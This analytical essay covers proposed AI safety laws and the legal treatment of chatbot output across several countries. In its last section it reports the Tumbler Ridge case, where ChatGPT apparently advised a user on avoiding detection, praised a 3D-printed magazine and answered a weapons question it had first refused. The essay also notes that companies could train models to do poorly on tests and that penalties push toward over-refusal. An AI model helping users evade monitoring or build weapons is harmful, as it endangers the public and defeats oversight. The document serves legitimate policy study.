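The FRONTIER Act is the furthest advanced of several rival proposals in Congress. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Obernolte's office. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Both chambers are unlikely to pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027. If they don't, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

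| | FRONTIER Act | Senate draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Introduced bill | Negotiation, with no published text in mid-September | Private draft shared with members of Congress |
| Main duty | Safety framework, audits and incident reports | Duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks | Testing, safety plans, public reports and incident reports |
| Who could stop a model | Secretary of Commerce, by order | Federal government | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
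| Trigger | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Government judges the model unsafe | Foreseeable, near-term risk above $1 billion or 50 people |
| State laws | Overrides those on the same subjects | Overrides them | Overrides some |

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) borrows California's definition of catastrophic risk but changes the clause on weapons. It covers "assistance that is not publicly available" in developing or releasing a weapon, and adds cyber weapons to the CBRN list. The help no longer has to be "expert-level", which widens the clause, since simple help would count if nobody else offered it. But the words "not publicly available" may also narrow it. The separate exclusion for public information still does not count other foundation models as public sources, while the weapons clause has no such limit. A developer could therefore argue that help is publicly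 available once a downloadable model gives it.

Larger companies have more duties. Any company that has used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model must publish a report on each new model. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also have a framework and a yearly audit. Those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that the Commerce Department would license.

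These organizations would judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, which the state laws avoid doing. Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. This standard would be hard to apply. Suppose a model brings $10 billion a year in benefits and has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping to kill a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, or $1 billion if the verifier values a life at $10 million, so the model passes. If the chance is one in 500, the expected loss is 2,000 lives a year, or $20 billion, and the model fails. No existing test could establish which of the two probabilities is right.

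Section 8 would let the government stop a model, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A verification organization that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful violations would be crimes.

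The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". A catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster, so a model that already gives novices usable weapons instructions arguably presents an imminent risk, even if nobody is planning an attack. But a court might well require something closer to actual danger.

The bill would also require reports of loss of control and theft of model weights, even if no one was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum commentary on the bill, notes that the government could therefore learn about many events but act only on large ones. Even so, if a model evaded its safeguards to answer a weapons question, the incident would not be reportable unless harm followed.

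**Planned changes.** Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not endorsed the changes, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The original bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on the subjects it covers, so an Illinois audit requirement would disappear even if federal auditors proved ineffective. The new version would override only weaker state laws, so developers might face a stricter rule in every state that wanted one. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Companies prefer the original approach to state laws because they train one model for the whole country, while states prefer the new one because Congress rarely updates laws.

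Senators Ted Cruz, John Thune and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would require companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. It would let the government block the release of some models, subject to challenge in federal court, according to a Reuters report cited in Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. They were also considering letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

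A duty of care requires more of a company than a duty to follow its own plan, because a company could follow a poor plan fully and still fail to take reasonable care. A duty of care is also less predictable, because officials or judges decide afterwards what was reasonable, and they have no industry custom to guide them yet.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government halt a model only for a near and foreseeable risk above the limits in the state laws, which are $1 billion in damage or 50 people dead or badly hurt. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a suspension, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

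As Baker Botts summarizes it, that list omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, all of which the FRONTIER Act and the state laws include. A model that helped people make a chemical weapon could therefore stay on the market, no matter how dangerous it was. Requiring a judge's approval protects companies against an administration that wants to punish a critic or favor a rival. It also takes time, and a court used to weighing evidence of past conduct would have to rule on a disaster that has not happened. Anthropic would be among the companies regulated, which is a reason to examine its preferred limits closely, though industry drafts often supply much of the technical language in such laws.

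Other members of Congress want more drastic measures. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and a planned bill by Ted Lieu to require that companies remain able to shut down their systems. Democrats will control both chambers from January, but President Trump can veto what they pass. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus in early December on what a final law would contain or whether it should override state laws.

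### What Washington has done without a new law

In September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. AP reports that Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. Like the state laws, the accord asks companies to check themselves, but signatories can't be fined for skipping a check, and companies that didn't sign are unaffected. The accord may still matter if Congress later copies its terms, because companies find it awkward to oppose rules they have already agreed to.

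The Commerce Department also restricted foreign use of two Anthropic models in 2026. This kind of restriction depends on who is using a model and from where, so it could keep an ability away from a hostile government, but it doesn't change the answers available to a would-be attacker inside the United States. The state laws and the FRONTIER Act focus instead on what the model can do, regardless of the user's nationality.

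### Is computing power the right threshold?

Every law described here uses training computation to decide which models it covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same 10²⁶ threshold as the states, and justified it by the danger that models would help non-experts with CBRN weapons. Gupta and Reddie object that this justification is about models' effects, while the threshold measures an input, computation. They argue that the threshold therefore misses dangerous systems below it and burdens harmless ones above it.

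Their most vivid examples concern weapons rather than AI that answers questions. Ukraine uses small models with millions of parameters on modest hardware, and a Chinese dataset exists for training software to recognize radars and missile parts on US and allied warships. Such systems can help destroy a ship without being able to explain anything. Broad knowledge matters more for a chatbot and has tended to grow with computation, so computation works better as a measure for AI that provides information than these examples suggest.

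Training-compute thresholds work badly for models near the cutoff. Epoch's rough estimate puts GPT-5 above the European threshold but below the American one. OpenAI released GPT-5 with extra biological safeguards, yet a model trained with the same amount of compute would not by itself require a report in California unless later training raised its total above the threshold.

Gupta and Reddie would define weaponization by intent and ability instead. Their definition covers a system that someone deliberately uses to do physical, digital or psychological harm, to gain an advantage in a conflict, or to give real help toward either. It also covers a system that has the "objective immediate capability" to do these things, so a model able to design new pathogens would qualify whatever its developer intended. They would measure such abilities with tests that people keep updating and try to defeat.

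This definition would cover small but dangerous models that currently escape regulation, but it is too broad. The same model may be able to design both pathogens and vaccines, and "psychological harm" includes targeted propaganda, which almost any good chatbot can now write. A rule based on this definition could treat most leading models as weapons and so fail to separate the dangerous ones from the rest.

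Defenders of computing thresholds can point to the criteria in SB 53, which orders California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year and to prefer ones that are simple, that a company can apply before it starts training, and that outsiders can verify. A count of training operations meets all three conditions fairly well. A test of dangerous ability meets none of them easily, because it needs a finished model and skilled testers, and a company could train its model to do poorly on it. The threshold identifies which companies must check their models for danger, not which models are dangerous.

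Training computation is a reasonable way to decide which developers must test their models, but regulators shouldn't ignore every developer below the threshold. The EU's approach is sounder than relying on computation alone, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk based on other evidence, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is safe.

The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. Raising them makes sense if ordinary models come to use 10²⁶ operations and the law starts to cover small firms. But developers also learn to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations today could be matched three years later by an equally capable one that takes 1.5 × 10²⁵, which the law would not cover.

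Legislators have tried to regulate cheaper models. New York's original RAISE Act also covered models trained on the output of a frontier model, a technique called distillation, if the computing cost more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended act has no such clause. A federal bill, reproduced in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), covered models built specifically for biology or chemistry, but only above 10²⁶ operations, far more than such models normally use.

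**Revenue and spending.** Financial thresholds spare universities and small firms, and address Gupta and Reddie's complaint that only rich companies can afford to comply. But they can also exempt a rich laboratory with nothing to sell. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year on a model and had no revenue would not count as a large developer under California's law or the FRONTIER Act, which requires both high spending and more than $50 million in revenue. Anthropic's proposal would cover it, because spending over $1 billion a year on AI research is enough on its own.

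### Bombs, guns and riots

The casualty threshold excludes most of the violence that chatbots have been linked to so far. The Seoul motel killings involved two deaths and common drugs, and the Las Vegas and Palm Springs bombings were far below the scale at which the state laws apply. Even chemical plots have rarely caused mass casualties. The laws still affect how developers treat chemistry questions, because a developer can foresee a risk of mass casualties before any occur. However, an attack that killed ten people would probably not be a reportable incident.

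The list of weapons excludes even more than the casualty threshold does, because explosives and firearms are not CBRN weapons. If a chatbot taught someone to make a conventional bomb that killed 60 people, the attack would exceed the American casualty threshold but still fall outside the definition, because the model gave advice and did not act on its own. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap. The EU's general definition of systemic risk mentions public security and could include such a case, but explosives are not among the four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess.

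There is a reasonable argument for these omissions. Bomb-making instructions are old and widely available, so a frontier model adds less to them, and criminal law already punishes bombers. Enforcing a law that covered every harm a chatbot might assist would also take far more staff than a state office has. But the argument depends on how much AI adds, which nobody has measured for bombs, and companies have less reason to measure it when the law does not require it.

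These laws barely cover public disorder. The American definitions would not apply to a riot, even one that injured more than 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage, because inciting a crowd is neither help with a CBRN weapon nor an act that the model carries out alone. The one exception is the EU Code, which covers "harmful manipulation", meaning the strategic distortion of what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or personal targeting aimed at large populations or important decision-makers.

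That definition would plausibly cover an extremist group that used a model to hold thousands of private conversations with angry people before a march. A developer that signed the Code has to consider whether its model makes such a campaign much easier. The definition fits the false rumor about the Southport killer poorly, because a person could write that one sentence without a model. It also fits a chatbot's own wrong guess poorly, because a mistake is not a strategy. Where the definition does apply, the developer has to assess and reduce the risk, but officials gain no power to decide which political messages a model may write.

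## What may the law forbid a chatbot to say?

American law can punish someone who teaches bomb-making to help someone else commit a crime, but it gives the government little power to forbid particular answers. Britain also punishes people for keeping or viewing some kinds of information, and China bans whole categories of political content. Most of the older offenses depend on what a speaker meant or knew, which is hard to establish when a chatbot wrote the words. Canada and Britain are therefore moving toward requiring the companies that run chatbots to reduce the risk of harmful answers, even if nobody intended harm.

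### Teaching, inciting and publishing in the United States

Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted a recipe for a similar bomb on the internet. The Senate soon voted to ban such instructions, but negotiators from the two chambers removed the ban from three bills, partly because of concerns about free speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003). The ban became law in 1999.

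The resulting statute, 18 U.S.C. 842(p), makes it a crime to teach or distribute information on making or using an explosive, a destructive device or a weapon of mass destruction, with the intent that somebody use it for a federal crime of violence. It is also a crime to give a person such information while knowing that this person intends to use it for such a crime. The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison. The statute also applies to companies, which risk a fine of up to $500,000. It covers fire bombs and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but not ordinary rifles and shotguns, so it does not apply to advice given to a gunman unless he also asks about bombs.

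The First Amendment protects even the advocacy of violence in most circumstances. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned a Ku Klux Klan leader's conviction and held that a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the court protected a man at an antiwar demonstration who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, because he had at most urged illegal action at some indefinite future time. If a chatbot encouraged someone sitting alone at home to break the law, the lawless action would rarely be imminent.

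Courts treat instructions differently from advocacy. In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and his nurse, using many of the techniques in *Hit Man*, a manual from the publisher Paladin. The victims' relatives sued, and in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment did not bar their claim. Paladin, which later settled, had conceded for the purposes of that ruling that it intended the book to help would-be murderers. No maker of a general-purpose chatbot would concede that, so the precedent better fits somebody who removes the refusals from an open-weight model and advertises it to people planning attacks.

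In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), a federal judge stopped a political magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works because it might help another country build one sooner, although its author had used unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material, so no appeals court decided whether the ban was lawful. The case supports the argument that assembling public facts can be dangerous in itself, which is also the difficulty with the public-information exclusion in California's SB 53. But the judge could read the article before publication, and a court could not practically do the same for a chatbot, which writes a new answer for every user.

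### British terrorism offenses

British law also punishes the person who has the information. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offense to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offense to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence to 15 years. The prosecution does not have to prove a terrorist purpose. A reasonable excuse is a defense, and the Act names journalism and academic research as examples.

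In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords limited the offense to information that by its nature calls for an explanation, so an ordinary street map does not count even if a bomber would find it useful. The defendant had collected material on explosives while in custody and said he did it to annoy the staff. The judges did not accept this as a reasonable excuse.

Section 58 is easy to apply to a chatbot's user because it requires no finding about what the chatbot meant. Someone who saves a detailed answer about explosives has a record of it, and someone who only reads it on a screen has arguably viewed it online. But the offense does little to restrain the company that runs the chatbot, and it makes people who were only curious explain themselves to the police.

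Section 1 of the Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offense to publish a statement that reasonable members of the public would probably understand as encouraging terrorism, if the publisher intends that effect or is reckless about it. The encouragement can be indirect, as when someone glorifies a past attack in a way that invites imitation. Because it also need not lead to anything soon, the section forbids much speech that *Brandenburg* protects.

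### Whose intent?

Apart from section 58, these offenses require a court to judge someone's state of mind. A chatbot is not a legal person, so a prosecutor cannot charge it. A user who asks how to make a bomb has a purpose, but has not taught anyone else to make one. As with the bans on assisting weapon-makers, the developer usually knows nothing about the particular user.

If a man told a chemist that he wanted to blow up a clinic and asked how to do it, she would commit the second offense in 842(p) by telling him, because she knew what he planned. If he asks a chatbot instead and it tells him, only a computer program has received the statement that would have proved the chemist's knowledge.

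Prosecutors could still show knowledge if an employee had read the man's messages. American courts also count willful blindness as knowledge, meaning that someone believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. But relying on knowledge discourages companies from reviewing conversations, because prosecutors could use what a company learns against it.

Recklessness is easier to prove than intent. In *R v Hamilton* (2005), the Supreme Court of Canada considered the case of a man who had sent emails advertising files that included bomb-making instructions and a program for generating credit card numbers. It held that counseling a crime requires either intent that the crime be committed or awareness of an unjustified risk that it is likely to follow. A developer whose own tests show that its model could help a novice build a weapon knows of a risk. But it could reply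 that no particular crime was likely, because hardly any of its users would commit one.

Canadian officials disagree about whether this is a gap in the law. After reports that ChatGPT had coached the Tumbler Ridge school shooter, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked for a "clearer pathway for human and corporate accountability" in the Criminal Code (Narcity, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*). The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law is already "technology-neutral" and applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor, told the Canadian Press that existing offenses and the pending Bill C-34 would together give prosecutors enough (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). The minister's office is right that the law's wording is neutral, but neutral wording does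 not make it easier to prove what a company knew.

### Speech, product or undecided

Victims can also sue, and civil claims such as negligence don't require proof that the company meant harm. In the United States, such a suit may depend on whether the court regards a chatbot's output as speech. If it does, the First Amendment limits liability as it would for a book. If the court instead regards the chatbot as a product, the main question is whether its design was defective.

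The best-known ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and she sued its developer and Google. The defendants compared the chatbot to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The Supreme Court has protected video games as speech since 2011.

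In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the suit over the chatbot app Character.AI. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech", Futurism reports. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center, and she let the company invoke its users' right to receive what the chatbot wrote. *Judge: Product Suit Over Character.AI Proceeds* (Mealey's, 2025) overstates the ruling by reporting that she found the output unprotected. She also accepted that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

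In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on the Technology & Marketing Law Blog, law professor Eric Goldman drew attention to the order's words "at this stage". He also noted that it was unclear what role the First Amendment gave the defendants if they were not claiming to be publishers. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the ruling a mistake. The free-speech organization FIRE agreed and supported an immediate appeal. Its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* called the judge's analysis cursory and argued that courts had rejected similar claims against other media for decades. The parties settled in early 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the order.

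The best argument for protecting chatbot output is that readers have the same interest in information whoever or whatever wrote it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a pervasive tool for communication, finding information and creating knowledge. Without any protection, a government could forbid chatbots to criticize it. But the more companies claim a chatbot's words as their own expression, the easier it is to hold them responsible for those words. Relying on users' rights avoids this problem, which may be why that argument succeeded in *Garcia*.

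FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* puts more weight on an older case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*. Two people who trusted *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* ate poisonous ones in 1988 and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book as a defective product, because authors who feared such claims would avoid any subject on which a reader might get hurt. It distinguished books from aeronautical charts, which are technical tools that pilots use much like a compass. A chatbot resembles the book when it explains the history of nerve gas, but is more like the chart when it works out a dose for one patient or corrects one user's failed experiment.

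Courts now face this question in cases about violence. Survivors and relatives of people killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University are suing OpenAI. One widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Capriel, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, 2026). OpenAI responds that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting (Curley, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, 2026). It also argues that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). In late November, it asked the court to dismiss the amended claims too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*,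 2026).

The argument about factual information is OpenAI's strongest, because a library would have the same defense. It would be weaker if the plaintiffs could show that the chatbot responded to signs of a planned attack by encouraging the user, as they allege, but no court has tested their allegations. OpenAI also cannot count on Section 230, the American statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post, because a chatbot composes its own answers. FIRE cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, so appeals courts will probably have to settle some of these questions.

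### Canada's Bill C-34

When the law places a duty on the service, the regulator judges the company's precautions and does not have to prove a guilty mind. On 10 June 2026, Canada's government introduced a bill with such a duty, though the bill is best known for setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts. The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) defines a chatbot service as a publicly accessible AI system that converses in natural language and can be used to simulate a lasting human relationship. General-purpose chatbots would probably qualify, because the test is what people can use a system for. An open-weight model running offline on a private computer would not, because the system must communicate over the internet. The government has not yet set the number of users above which the duties apply.

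The operator would have to take measures "adequate to mitigate the risk" that its chatbot communicates harmful content. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, three of which bear on weapons and disorder:

- Content that incites violence actively encourages or threatens violence or property damage. In its context, it must also be capable of causing someone to act in a way that could seriously injure a person, endanger a life or disrupt an essential service.
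- Terrorism or violent extremism content includes recruitment, encouragement and "training, skills or expertise" for an attack with a political, religious or ideological purpose. Content with a legitimate purpose, such as journalism, education or art, does not count.
- Content that foments hatred expresses detestation of people on grounds such as race or religion and is likely to spread it. Merely offensive or insulting content does not count.

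These definitions depend mostly on the content and its context, so the regulator would not have to decide what the chatbot meant. A plain list of ways to get past a police line might not count as incitement, since it doesn't encourage anyone to act, but it could count as terrorist training if the planned attack met the definition of terrorism.

Two other duties concern the chatbot's behavior. The operator would have to reduce the risk that the chatbot encourages acts that could cause death or serious injury. If a user expresses an intention to commit such an act, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation at once and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The second duty is easier to apply than a rule about content, because the user's words trigger it.

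The bill protects expression less on chatbots than on social media. A social media company would not have to adopt measures that "unreasonably or disproportionately limit users' expression", but the duty covering chatbots has no such clause. The chatbot duty also lacks the list of factors, such as the company's size and technical capacity, that the new Digital Safety Commission would use to judge a social media company's measures. The Commission would have to take freedom of expression into account when writing regulations and guidelines, but a user whom a chatbot wrongly refused to answer could not rely directly on that requirement.

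C-34 is not yet law and must still pass the House and Senate. It passed second reading on 29 October, according to *Liberal online safety bill puts new regulator at centre of free speech fight*, an article in Rebel News, a partisan right-wing outlet. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that in early December the bill was still before the Commons heritage committee, and that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, said he was open to "reasonable" amendments. Geist (2026) reports in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that an opposition MP cited government estimates of 12 to 18 months or more to appoint the regulator and write the rules. Canada's constitution permits reasonable limits on expression, and its Supreme Court upheld a criminal ban on hate propaganda in 1990, so a law like this has a better chance of surviving a constitutional challenge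 than it would in the United States.

### Britain's Online Safety Act

Under the Online Safety Act 2023, search services and services where users share content must assess the risk of illegal content and run systems to reduce it. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. In 2024 Ofcom said that the Act covers a chatbot if it searches several websites or if users can share its output with each other on the same service. A chatbot that does not search websites and talks to one person at a time falls outside these categories.

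In January 2026, when people were using Grok to make sexualized images of real women, Ofcom said it could not investigate their creation on the standalone Grok service. The following month, the government promised to amend its Crime and Policing Bill to apply the illegal-content duties to all chatbot providers.

Content is illegal under the Act if it amounts to certain offenses, including encouraging terrorism and provoking violence. A provider must judge whether there are reasonable grounds to infer every element of the offense, including the mental element, such as intent. If a bot wrote the content, the relevant state of mind is that of whoever may be assumed to control the bot. For a troll's network of fake accounts, that person is the troll. For a general-purpose chatbot, it might be the company, which wants no violence, or the user who wrote the prompt. If it is the company, an answer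 could encourage violence and still lack the mental element that makes it illegal. This is less of a problem for offenses that require only recklessness. Canada's bill mostly avoids it by defining harmful content without reference to an offense.

### China's content rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public on the mainland. They forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, promotes separatism, terrorism or violence, or undermines national unity or social stability. They also forbid false and harmful information that other laws prohibit. The provider is responsible for the content as its producer, so the Measures don't have to settle whose speech it is. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and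 report to the authorities. Services capable of shaping public opinion or mobilizing people must also pass a security assessment.

A 2024 technical standard sets tests for whether a model follows the prohibitions. A provider keeps one bank of questions that its model should refuse and another of questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system, history and culture. The model must refuse at least 95% of a sample from the first bank and no more than 5% of a sample from the second. The 5% limit restricts overblocking, but only of questions that the rules allow.

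### One protest under four sets of rules

Suppose a user says there will be a march outside the town hall on Saturday and asks how a dozen friends could provoke the crowd into attacking the police. The chatbot replies with a few encouraging words and a plan that involves no explosives.

In the United States, *Brandenburg* would probably protect the encouragement, because Saturday is days away. The plan is closer to instruction, but 842(p) doesn't apply without explosives or another listed weapon. A separate federal offense, 18 U.S.C. 231, covers teaching techniques capable of causing injury or death for use in a civil disorder. Its wording includes teachers who had "reason to know" of that use, which is easier to prove than actual knowledge. But a court might read those words narrowly to protect speech, and the company would reply that no employee saw the request. A lawsuit by an injured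 officer is more likely than a prosecution.

In Britain, the user could be charged if he urged his friends to carry out the plan, since encouraging or assisting a crime is itself an offense. Prosecuting the company would require proof of what its staff believed. Ofcom could act if the service comes under the Online Safety Act, the answer counts as illegal content, and the company's systems for preventing such answers were inadequate.

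If C-34 were in force, the Canadian operator would have three problems. The chatbot encouraged violence that could cause serious injury, its reply probably met the definition of incitement, and it carried on after the user had expressed an intention to cause harm. The regulator would then have to consider whether the company's measures were adequate, because one bad answer does not prove that they were inadequate. In China, the answer directly breaks the rules, and the provider must stop such output and report it.

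Now suppose that a second user asks only for a leaflet urging people to join the march peacefully.

| Rules | Plan for attacking the police | Leaflet for a peaceful march |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Encouragement probably protected; company liable only if a court finds the necessary knowledge, or in a civil suit | Protected |
| United Kingdom | Possible offense by the user; duties on the company if the Act covers the service | Lawful |
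| Canada under C-34 | Probably harmful content, and a duty to interrupt the chat | Lawful, though a cautious company might refuse |
| China | Forbidden | Refusal likely if officials regard the march as a threat to stability |

The major developers already try to refuse the first request everywhere, so the law makes less difference to that request than the table suggests. The law matters more for the leaflet, because a rule against undermining stability lets officials decide which marches people may organize.

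### Overblocking, political abuse and research

The most common objection to duties on services is that companies will refuse too much. Josh Dehaas of the Canadian Constitution Foundation told MPs that companies facing heavy penalties would have a strong incentive to remove controversial but lawful speech, Rebel News reports. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association warned of the same effect. One of its directors also objected to letting AI systems and employees with little legal training decide what is unlawful, according to Western Standard's *Civil liberties group warns federal online safety bill could lead to digital ID and censorship*.

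Suppose that one chatbot answer in a million on some subject leads to a $1 million penalty. The expected cost is $1 per answer, far more than a company earns by giving one. The company would therefore refuse all million requests, although 999,999 of the answers would have done no harm that a regulator could punish. FIRE expects companies to withhold useful everyday information first, such as which chemicals to use to clean a bathroom.

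The reply is that C-34 and the Online Safety Act penalize inadequate systems rather than single answers, so a company that can show it took reasonable precautions should not be penalized for one failure. C-34 also provides a due diligence defense. These protections considerably weaken the objection, but only if companies can predict what the regulator will consider adequate. Geist complains that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to future regulations, and a company that cannot tell what the law requires will block more answers than it needs to.

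Supporters of the bill reply that leaving chatbots alone also does harm. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a pediatrician, told the committee that chatbots had given detailed advice on swallowing large numbers of pills, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* argues that digital services should be responsible for the risks of their systems because they design them. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, wants American courts to impose that responsibility. These arguments are stronger for self-harm, where a chatbot may be talking to a vulnerable child, than for disorder, where there is little evidence that chatbots contribute.

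A second objection is that governments will use such powers against their critics. China's rules are the obvious example, but the danger is not limited to authoritarian states. Under C-34, later regulations could add new kinds of harmful chatbot behavior without another vote in Parliament. The bill itself sets the seven categories of harmful content, however, and Canadian courts can strike down a regulation that limits expression unreasonably. Chinese courts cannot overturn the *Interim Measures* on constitutional grounds, even though China's constitution promises freedom of speech. Independent courts therefore offer real protection, but they are too slow to help a user whose chatbot refuses to work on a leaflet the day before a march.

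The same material can be lawful for a researcher or journalist and forbidden to someone else. A reporter investigating extremist recruitment may need a chatbot to translate and explain a group's propaganda. The legitimate-purpose exclusion in C-34 should protect that answer, but the chatbot cannot verify that the user is a reporter. In Britain, the reporter can rely on section 58's defense, but may be arrested before having a chance to raise it. Programs for vetted users are mostly for scientists and security specialists, and newsrooms could reasonably object to asking a technology company for permission to do their work.

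Defenders can fairly say that a chatbot's refusal limits expression less than removing a published article does, because a refused reporter may still read the propaganda elsewhere. That is true for a large newspaper with translators on staff, but a freelancer or a student writing about political violence loses more from a refusal.

Canadian MPs could meet several of these objections and still keep the duty. They could make the clause that protects users' expression on social media cover chatbots too, and extend the exclusion for legitimate purposes to content that incites violence. To check for wrongful refusals, the Commission could also create a question bank like the second one in China's standard, with questions about protest, policing, drugs and extremism that a lawful user might ask.

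## Should companies report users who ask about weapons or attacks?

Neither the United States nor Canada requires an AI company to tell the police when a user appears to be planning an attack. Companies decide for themselves, which has been hard to defend since OpenAI chose not to report a Canadian user who later killed eight people. A duty to report every worrying question would be worse, because attackers are so rare that even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. The case is stronger for a narrow duty, limited to serious threats that a trained person has read and judged credible.

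### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, an automated system at OpenAI flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. Employees read the conversations to decide whether the account broke the company's rules and whether to refer it to the police. They banned the account but did not refer it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, later wrote to Canada's AI minister. OpenAI has admitted both decisions. According to Narcity, the account had discussed an attack on a famous real mall. Some employees had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal report recounted in Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped "sadistic" school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026).

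On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and 11-year-old brother at home. She then drove to the local secondary school, where she killed five children and an educator before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after hearing of the attack. It discovered only after her name became public that she had opened a second account, which its system for recognizing banned users had missed. The ban had alerted her that OpenAI was monitoring her use but had given the police no information.

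Mother Jones is the only source for what she did with the second account. Its reporter reviewed part of the chat history and spoke to unnamed sources. Mother Jones reports that ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again, and that she discussed guns, homemade explosives and mass shootings with it until February. ChatGPT complimented her on a photo of a large-capacity magazine she had 3D-printed, and offered to help when the magazine later failed. It refused to answer a question about a printed rifle part, then answered when she tried again. OpenAI did not respond to Mother Jones's questions, and no court has examined the logs.

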